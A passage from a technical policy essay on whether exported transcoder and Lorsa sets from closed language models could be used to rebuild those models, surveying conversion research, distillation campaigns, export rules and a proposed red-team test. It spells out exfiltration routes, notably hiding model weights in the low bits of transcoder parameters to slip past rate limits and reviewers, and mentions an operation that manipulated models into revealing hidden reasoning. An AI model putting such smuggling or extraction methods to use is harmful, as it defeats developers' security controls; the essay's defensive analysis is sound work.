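$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\mathrm{top}\,K} z_i^h\, w_O^h$$

An original attention head carries many numbers at once, 128 in Llama 3.1 8B, while a Lorsa head carries only one, $z$. Like a transcoder feature, a Lorsa head has one vector for what it detects, $w_V^h$, and another for what it writes, $w_O^h$. Suppose a head's attention pattern puts 0.95 on "Sally" and 0.05 on "sad", and $w_V^h$ gives 2 for "Sally" and 0 for "sad". Then $z$ is $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 0 = 1.9$, and the head adds 1.9 times $w_O^h$.

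For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the team trained about 32,000 such heads to replace the 32 original ones, and 128 of the new heads are active per token. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry the first number to the end. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

The choice of where to read is the least simplified part of Lorsa. Performance dropped when the researchers made its query and key matrices smaller than the original's, so they kept the original size and let groups of 128 heads share one set. Such a group, according to He and colleagues, is almost identical in form to an original head, apart from the sparsity. By their count, a Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces. For all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that comes to about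 17 billion parameters, more than twice as many as in the whole model. Most of the heads were inactive, so many of those parameters were wasted.

### Replacing both kinds of layer

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined Lorsas with transcoders in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied a version of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network treats the 64 squares of the board as 64 tokens. The network solved 93% of a set of checkmate puzzles without searching ahead. The team trained a transcoder and a Lorsa for each of the network's 15 blocks. Each transcoder and Lorsa had 16,384 features, with 30 active per square.

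In every layer, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times the average length of the true output, and the explained variance was above 0.6 (an FVU below 0.4). The Lorsas did worst in the middle layers. Explained variance is the more informative figure for judging a copy, because the first figure also counts the layer's average output as part of what the stand-in gets right, and a constant can supply that. This is how both figures can hold even though the second sounds much worse. Suppose the outputs have an average squared length of 100. An error with 0.3 times their length has a squared length of about 9. If that were 40% of the variance, the variance would be only 22.5, and the other 77.5 would come from the average output.

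A transcoder works on one square at a time, so it can use information about another square only after attention has brought that information over. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 also covers that square. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting that link in all three lowered the move's probability to 23.4%, and subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%.

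These experiments changed features inside the original network, and its own layers did the rest of the calculation. The error figures describe each layer separately, so they also don't show how well the network would play with all 30 layers replaced.

Language models now have complete replacements too. The Qwen3-1.7B set mentioned earlier, which adds Lorsas to transcoders, is one of the *Complete Replacement Models* that the developers of *Llamascopium*, an OpenMOSS software library, announced in February 2026. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that its circuit charts list, for each attention feature, the pairs of features that led it to read from one position rather than another, which is the kind of explanation that was missing for "Aunt Sally".

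A recipient could run such a model on any text with the embedding matrix and the rescaling numbers, without any of the original MLP or attention matrices. Neither announcement gives figures for how well it predicts text when it runs without corrections. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 blocks, so the complete replacement has 56 stand-ins, twice as many as a full set of transcoders, and each one adds its own error to the residual stream.

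A complete replacement may also contain more of the original weights than one would expect from its name. Lin and colleagues initialized their chess Lorsas with the network's own query and key matrices, and placed the output vectors in the space that the original heads write to. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) initializes the value and output vectors from the original heads in a similar way, and suggests that the idea could improve transcoders. This initialization is meant to improve training, because attention outputs occupy only part of the residual stream's dimensions and features that start elsewhere tend to die.

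He and colleagues compared their trained Lorsas with the original heads and found that the query and key matrices weren't simply copies of the original heads' matrices. A developer would need to make this comparison for each set of Lorsas before releasing it, as with transcoders that start from the original neurons.

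## Could a recipient build a working model from the export?

A recipient who had only the transcoders would need new attention layers, embeddings and rescaling parameters before the set could process any text. The closest evidence on how hard that would be comes from work on making models faster. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, so several teams have taken a finished open model, kept its MLPs, and trained more efficient layers to move information between positions. None of them rebuilt a language model from transcoders, but their results show how much training the other parts need when the MLPs are already in place.

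### Keeping the MLPs and replacing attention

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, by replacing its 24 attention layers with a version of Mamba-2, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token. Their method, MOHAWK, first trains each new layer to mix positions in the same proportions as the original attention pattern, then to reproduce the attention layer's output. Finally, it copies in the original MLPs, embeddings, output matrix and rescaling numbers, and trains the whole model to match the original's next-token probabilities.

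Converting Phi-1.5 used 3 billion tokens, 2% of the 150 billion used to train it. On six tests of common sense and language understanding, the converted model averaged 62.6% and the original 64.9%, while guessing would score about 29%. The best Mamba model of similar size in the comparison, trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens, averaged 59.7%. The conversion would take about 15 hours on one H100 chip, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, plus the time needed to run the original model alongside.

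The copied parts hardly needed adjusting. The model scored 61.4% when the team trained only the new layers and froze the MLPs, embeddings and output matrix, compared with 62.7% when they trained everything.

Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, converted larger chat models with 20 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion behind Llama 3. They kept some of the original attention layers and initialized the replacements with weights from the layers they removed. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 8.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. The Mamba-2 versions did worse as fewer original attention layers remained:

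| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.32 | 78.0% | 59.4% |
| 25% | 6.74 | 76.9% | 38.1% |
| 12.5% | 6.48 | 72.2% | 35.0% |
| None | 5.64 | 70.3% | Not reported |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, while GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Keeping an eighth of the attention layers instead of half lowered the HellaSwag score by 6 points and the GSM8K score by 24. Most of the six tests used for Phi-1.5 resemble HellaSwag, so its small loss may understate the damage to multi-step reasoning.

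Later conversions have reached bigger models with less training. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters using 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the number used to train the originals. The largest conversion cost under $2,000, and the paper describes its quality as close to the original's. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) compares several other methods, which used between 20 million and 20 billion tokens. One that used only 40 million has been applied to a model of 405 billion parameters. Only two of the conversions were reported to find information in texts longer than 8,000 tokens, both on models of at most 8 billion parameters.

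A recipient would be in a far worse position than these teams. If it were in the same position, money would not be much of an obstacle.

### What those teams had and a recipient would lack

All these teams had the complete original model. They copied its MLPs exactly and could inspect its internal values at every step of training. *Llamba* (2025), which applied MOHAWK to Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, also copied the embeddings, output matrix and rescaling numbers. According to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), lightweight conversion methods mainly train each new layer to match the attention layer it replaces. The low prices therefore depend on access that a closed developer would not give.

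One of Bick and colleagues' experiments shows how much this access matters. They took Phi-1.5, reset its attention layers to random values, kept everything else, and retrained it on 5 billion tokens with different kinds of help from the original:

| What the new attention layers learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns, layer outputs and final predictions | 64.9% |
| Layer outputs and final predictions | 64.3% |
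| Layer outputs only | 63.1% |
| Final predictions only | 59.9% |

The rebuilt model matched the original's 64.9% with all three kinds of help. With final predictions alone, it scored 5 points lower, a loss of about 14% of the original's margin over guessing. A recipient could do no better than the result in the last row unless the export also included records from inside the model.

The last row gives some reason for concern. Pythia 1.4B, an ordinary transformer of about the same size, scored 54.8% after training on 300 billion tokens, 60 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Phi-1.5 was trained on different text and the rebuilt model also kept Phi-1.5's embeddings. Still, someone with the exact MLPs and embeddings seems able to skip much of the training.

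Wang and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained without matching individual layers. They kept half the original attention layers in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and initialized the replacements for the other half randomly instead of from the old attention weights. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 48% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 1.0, the lowest possible. More training or different data might have helped, but keeping the exact MLPs and half the exact attention layers wasn't enough to make this method work.

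Even with perfect MLPs, training on predictions alone has produced results ranging from a fairly good small model to a useless one. A recipient of transcoders would start with imperfect MLPs. The full replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues kept the original attention layers, yet it matched the original model's top prediction on only half of the selected tokens. New attention layers would add their own errors.

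New attention layers might learn to compensate for some of the transcoders' errors. A recipient could also retrain the transcoders, and wouldn't need to keep their features readable. Neuron features might make the set a better starting point, although the recipient couldn't identify them. But the more the recipient has to retrain, the more of the final model's ability comes from the new training data rather than the export.

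The recipient would also get less information from each prediction. Bick and colleagues used the original model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but a commercial API usually returns only text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the top tokens.

An API can still reveal more than its designers intended. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack would give a recipient one missing part, the output matrix, but only up to an unknown linear transformation, so it wouldn't fit the transcoders' vectors directly. The recipient would still lack the attention layers, because the attack recovers only the final layer.

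Recorded activations would place a recipient higher in the table, but how much higher depends on how many tokens the recordings cover. MOHAWK's first two stages used 240 million tokens. At the 67 kilobytes per token that *CLT-Forge* reported for Llama 3.2 1B, recording that many would take about 16 terabytes. A sample for checking claims about features, with 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, would take 67 gigabytes but contain less than 0.5% as many tokens for training.

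### When the closed model started as an open one

If a company trains an open model further on its own data and keeps the result private, a recipient could still download the base model and get its attention layers, embeddings and MLPs. Further training usually changes these only slightly, so most of the parts missing from the export would already be close to those in the private model.

The exported transcoders might still not approximate the MLPs they replace closely enough to give the recipient the skill that the company added. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a hybrid of a reasoning model's attention layers and its base model's MLPs showed little of the reasoning skill, and adding transcoder adapters restored much of it but not all. A recipient would also have to use the base model's attention layers, a combination that Hu and colleagues didn't test.

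If the base model is public, a small adapter may be closer to a working copy of the closed model than a full set of ordinary transcoders with a hundred times as many features. Suppose the company's training changed an MLP's output by an amount equal to 5% of its variance, while the exported transcoder leaves 20% unexplained. Replacing the base model's MLP with the transcoder would then take that layer further from the closed model. An adapter only has to reproduce the 5%, because the base MLP supplies the rest exactly.

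### Training on the closed model's answers

A recipient who wants the closed model's abilities could instead ask it many questions and train a different model on the answers, which is a form of *distillation*. Developers routinely distill their own models, and most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for unauthorized distillation. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets included coding, software tool use and reasoning.

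Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, ThePrint reported that Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

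The US government has made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese firms. It names six companies, estimates that they took billions of tokens from American models, and concludes that distillation made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper.

These figures come from the companies that lost the data and from their government, and they count exchanges rather than gains in ability. The advisory's dates are also doubtful, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. Still, several companies evidently thought distillation was worth a great deal of effort.

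Distillation also costs little compared with developing a frontier model. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, the 13 billion tokens would cost about $195,000, before any discounts and excluding the cost of evading detection. The actor would spend this on improving a working model that already has its own attention layers and MLPs.

Someone collecting a model's answers can also switch to a newer model when the developer releases one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A transcoder set describes one version of one model, so it loses value when the developer releases a better one.

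### When an export could save an actor something

An actor who could train a good open model on a closed model's answers would gain little from transcoders. Rebuilding the closed model from transcoders would require research on an untested method, with a good chance that the result would be worse than the open model. It would also be harder to run. For Gemma 3 27B, the encoders alone in the wider public set of transcoders have about 87 billion parameters, four times as many as the original MLPs, and the model would have to use all of them on every token.

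The export becomes more valuable when a recipient can't get the original model's answers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the company's statement that the number of reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100.

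Whether that amounts to blocking access depends on the true figure within the range. If the cut applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 90% reduction would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February combined. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million.

An actor with no access at all to the closed model would also lack its predictions, so the new attention layers would have to learn from ordinary text. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* cites conversions that rely on a lot of ordinary next-token training, but those teams had the exact MLPs. The transcoders might still shorten training compared with starting from nothing. No experiment has measured by how much, and an open model would usually be a better starting point.

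Many closed models reason at length before answering and don't show users all of this reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, describes an operation that manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI says this reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and can help others reproduce a model's abilities.

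Transcoders trained on reasoning text would imitate the MLP computation behind it, and no filter on the API could prevent that. But to see new reasoning, the recipient would have to run a rebuilt model for thousands of tokens, and small errors have the most chances to do harm in runs that long. The texts exported to explain the features could leak reasoning more directly. If researchers label a feature with the passages that activate it most strongly, and those passages come from the model's private reasoning, the recipient can read them.

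**Unreleased models.** Outside evaluators may get enclave access to a model before its release, when nobody else can query it. A transcoder set could then be the only substantial information about the model's computation outside the company. Any head start this gave the recipient would normally end at release, when distillers could begin collecting the model's answers. It would last much longer if the developer decided the model was too dangerous to release. In that case, even a partial copy of the dangerous ability could matter. The recipient would again have no predictions to train on unless the evaluators had also exported many of the model's answers.

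In all three cases, the actor would need a skilled research team and plenty of computing power, and would have to lack a better source of the same ability. Teams with those resources can usually train or improve their own model, and groups without them probably couldn't finish the rebuilding. The export would therefore make a real difference to only a few actors, mainly well-equipped laboratories that want an ability of a particular closed model and can't get its outputs.

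How much the export would save a recipient is an open question, but researchers could test this without using a closed model. They could give two teams the same computing budget and the same limited supply of an open model's answers, give only one team the model's transcoders, and compare the models the teams produce. Both teams would also need to be free to start from a different open model, since a real actor would have that choice.

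## How should a full set be treated when researchers ask to export it?

Even if few actors could rebuild a closed model from its transcoders, the developer still has to answer the researchers' request. Existing rules were written for whole models and conflict on whether the set counts as model weights, so the developer can't simply look up the answer.

### Do existing rules cover transcoders?

The closest fit is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. It required a license to export the parameters, or "model weights", of an unpublished AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It defined parameters as "any value learned during training", which fits a transcoder's encoders, decoders and thresholds. But these are parameters of the transcoder, which takes far fewer operations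 to train than the original model. The estimate for a CLT on Gemma 2 9B was 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/14,000 of the rule's limit.

A technical note in the rule could raise that count. If more than 10% of the training operations use unpublished data from a single model, the exporter has to add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the exporter has to add the operations that trained it. Transcoders train entirely on one model's activations. If activations count as generated data, a set trained on a closed model above the threshold would need a license, even if training the set itself took very little compute.

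The note seems aimed at synthetic text, and this reading would cover too much. Under it, a *probe*, a simple classifier with a few thousand numbers that detects one property from activations, would need the same license as the full set. No exporter had to resolve the question. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule.

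In June 2026, Commerce instead sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before foreign nationals could use two named models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that, if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had controlled a model rather than its weights or source code. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). An order that names a model doesn't settle whether transcoders trained on it are part of that model.

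According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce has traditionally considered a technology released when someone transfers something that reveals it, such as source code. Access to weights probably qualifies, but a chatbot's answers probably don't. The essay also discusses object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a comparison. The rule on sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the US excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

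Transcoders fall between these cases. The recipient gets a file rather than answers, and some of its features approximate original neurons. But reconstructing a working model from the file would be laborious, as with object code. The comparison is also weaker for a file that crosses a border, because the exclusion concerns sharing inside the country.

European guidance uses a broader idea of a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Their main test for a general-purpose model is whether it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A transcoder set can generate output only when combined with attention layers, as in the full replacement model.

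The guidelines also differ from the US rule on whose training to count. When a provider checks whether a model falls in the EU's "systemic risk" class, it can leave out the training compute of a parent model used for distillation. It has to include the compute behind any existing weights built into the new model, even if they were only starting values. Transcoders that started from random numbers would therefore probably not inherit the original model's training compute. Transcoders whose encoders started as copies of neurons would, and so would a package that includes the original attention layers.

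That distinction is sensible, but the guidelines determine who must document a model and assess its risks. They don't determine what may leave a secure facility. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, is more relevant. Signatories agree to protect "unreleased model parameters" by keeping a registry of all copies, encrypting them and using confidential computing where appropriate. These measures don't mention networks trained to imitate the parameters. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety frameworks also focus on the theft of model weights, so each developer has to decide whether its protections should cover transcoders.

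A definition based on where the numbers in a file came from would cover a harmless probe as well as the full set, while one based on the compute used to train the set would usually miss both. It makes more sense to base the definition on what the recipient could do with the file.

### What each choice allows, and what research loses

| Choice | What the recipient could compute | Main loss to research |
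|---|---|---|
| Export only charts and statistics | Comparisons among recorded results | Testing new ideas requires a return to the enclave |
| Release a few layers | Approximate outputs of those MLPs for any input vector | Circuits that pass through the other layers |
| Release encoders alone | Which features activate on recorded vectors | What the features do |
| Release decoders alone | What each feature writes | What activates the features |
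| Release a narrow or very sparse set | Outputs of every MLP, with more error | Rare features and fine detail |
| Release the full set under contract | Outputs of every MLP | Checks by teams that haven't signed |
| Treat the full set as weights | Outputs of every MLP, but only where the weights may go | Speed, and the number of people who can take part |

Keeping the full set of transcoders in the enclave limits research less than it seems to, because error-corrected circuit tracing on a new prompt needs the original model anyway. The main drawback is that nobody can recheck a claim once access ends. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the transcoders and the original model in the enclave for an agreed number of years and letting other teams submit prompts.

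Charts are safe to export unless a recipient collects a very large number of them. Suppose a chart gives the strength of the direct connection between two features at the same position. Dividing that strength by the first feature's activation gives, apart from rescaling, the dot product of that feature's decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector. With enough of these products, a recipient could recover both layers' vectors, up to an unknown linear transformation. For two layers with 32,768 features each and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, this would take at least 130 million products. A thousand charts with 10,000 connections each would supply at most 10 million, spread over many pairs of layers. A reviewer could therefore approve charts routinely and cap the total.

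Releasing a few layers works for ordinary transcoders but not for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose predictions for later layers depend on all the earlier encoders. The reviewer would need a record of past releases, because three teams that each received a different third of the layers could combine them into the full set. A few layers could also be valuable on their own if the closed model started as an open one, since a recipient could insert them into the public base model.

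Splitting the set into halves protects it only if the recipient can't reconstruct the missing half. If a team exports the encoders along with recordings of the MLPs' inputs and outputs, the recipient can compute every feature's activation from the inputs. They can then find the decoders by linear regression, because a transcoder's output is a weighted sum of decoder vectors. With 32,768 features in a layer, the regression needs at least that many tokens, and more to estimate the decoders of rare features. A sample of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each has about 30 times as many. A team that releases only encoders should therefore not export the recorded outputs.

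Exporting a narrower or sparser set as a compromise gives up useful features for little protection. Based on the scaling results in *Cross-Layer TopK*, cutting a CLT for Qwen3-8B from 32,768 to 8,192 features per layer would raise its reconstruction error only from about 27% to 34%. Halving the number of active features instead would raise it to about 30%. Narrowing also doesn't hide the neurons well, since even the narrowest transcoder Shabalin and Piotrowski tested had rough matches for most of them.

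A contract preserves the most research value, since the team gets the whole set. It can forbid the team from rebuilding the model or sharing the file, and require secure storage, but it can't stop someone from stealing the file. Anyone can copy transcoders with basic technology, just as they can copy model weights, so a single leak is hard to contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its strict policy on weights partly on these grounds.

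### The file can be larger than the model

Some laboratories limit how much data can leave the systems that hold their weights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists "output rate limiting" among ways to reduce the risk of theft. Weights are large and most legitimate outputs are small, so a limit can slow theft without disrupting normal work.

A transcoder set can be much larger than the model it was trained on. At two bytes per parameter, the public CLT for Llama 3.2 1B is about 20 GB and the model is about 2.5 GB. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, exporting the model would take two and a half days and exporting the CLT would take 20. Any exception to the limit large enough for the CLT would therefore also be large enough for eight copies of the model.

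A dishonest team member could also use the CLT to smuggle the model out. Overwriting the last two bits of each of the CLT's 10.2 billion parameters could hide about 2.5 GB of data, roughly the size of the original model. In the common bfloat16 format, this would change each parameter by at most about 2%, so the transcoders would probably work almost as well as before, and a reviewer who tested only their performance could miss the hidden data. It would be safer to train the set with code that both sides have approved, delete dead features, and round the remaining parameters to fewer bits before export.

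File size is also a poor measure of what a set can do. Gemma Scope 2's narrower set for the 27B model would be about 22 GB, less than half the size of the model, and the wider one about 350 GB. A size limit between the two would allow the narrower set and block the wider one, although both imitate every MLP. The limit helps catch unplanned transfers, but someone still has to review each planned one.

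### Deep access doesn't have to mean export

Supporters of deeper outside access worry about developers evaluating their own models. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss problems they could find by examining its internals. Apollo Research's more recent case that models increasingly recognize tests strengthens this argument. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* accepts much of it, calling for reproducible evaluations and for evaluation teams, including independent ones, to get access to activations and gradients where appropriate.

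People who put security first focus on the damage a leak could do. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which data could leave. On this view, exporting a transcoder set would put a new object of unknown value outside those controls. If somebody later found a better way to rebuild a model from transcoders, the developer couldn't take back the sets it had already released.

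The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The argument for deep access is about examining the model, which researchers can do inside an enclave, and Casper and colleagues discuss safeguards against leaks. The harder disagreement is about who controls exports. If the developer decides what leaves, it could block an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk, and outsiders would have no way to tell. An independent reviewer with authority over exports would address that problem better than releasing the transcoders.

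The argument for export is strongest when a finding depends on the transcoders. If a team reports that a feature for deception is active during a safety test, other researchers may want to know whether the feature is real or an artifact of how the transcoders were trained. They could train a second set in the enclave, which would be a better check than re-examining the first. But if no other team can access the enclave, exporting the set may be the only way to let others examine it.

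### A test to run before release

An enclave holds everything needed to measure what a set could do in the wrong hands. The test should use the exact file that would leave, with the same activation rule and numerical precision, and let errors build up from layer to layer. It would need four runs:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Transcoders with the original attention layers | How good a copy the set would be if attention leaked too |
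| The same model after a short period of further training | How much a recipient could easily repair |
| Transcoders with newly trained attention layers | What a recipient could build from the export |
| New attention layers and new MLPs, with the same training budget | What the same effort would achieve without the export |

The third and fourth runs use the two-team comparison proposed earlier, with a red team acting as the attacker. Removing attention would be a bad test because even perfect copies of the MLPs would fail it.

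The results for each run should include the loss on ordinary text, the KL divergence from the original model, the share of pretraining compute recovered, and task scores. The tasks should cover long answers that the model generates itself, specialist knowledge, requests that the original model refuses, and the dangerous abilities that most concern the developer.

The best open model is a natural point of comparison, because a recipient could use it instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach when it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Suppose the original solves 80% of a set of hard problems and the best open model solves 60%:

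- If the transcoders solve 20% with the original attention layers, even after further training, the export adds little, and a contract should be enough.
- If they solve 75% with the original attention layers but 15% with new ones, the set is a good copy of the MLPs that a recipient would struggle to use. The developer could release it only if it were confident that the attention layers would stay secret.
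- If they solve 65% with new attention layers, while the run without transcoders solves 12%, the developer should treat the set as weights.

The test would take a manageable amount of compute for many models. Bick and colleagues trained their new layers on 3 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 800 hours on one H100 chip, or about four days on eight. Wide transcoders would multiply the compute needed, and a serious red team would need several attempts.

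Researchers who want the set would prefer a low score, and a developer looking for a reason to refuse would prefer a high one, so they should agree on the code, the budget and the thresholds in advance. They can then use the enclave's signed fingerprint to confirm which code ran. The developer would need to see only the scores. This would also fit the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, which bars signatories from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

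The sensible default is to treat a full set from a frontier model as weights, and to export charts and selected features instead, until researchers have run the test on open models such as Gemma 3 27B and know what scores to expect. Even a reassuring score would only show what one red team could do with current methods. A developer that is withholding a model it considers too dangerous should require a much wider margin, or keep the set in-house whatever the score.
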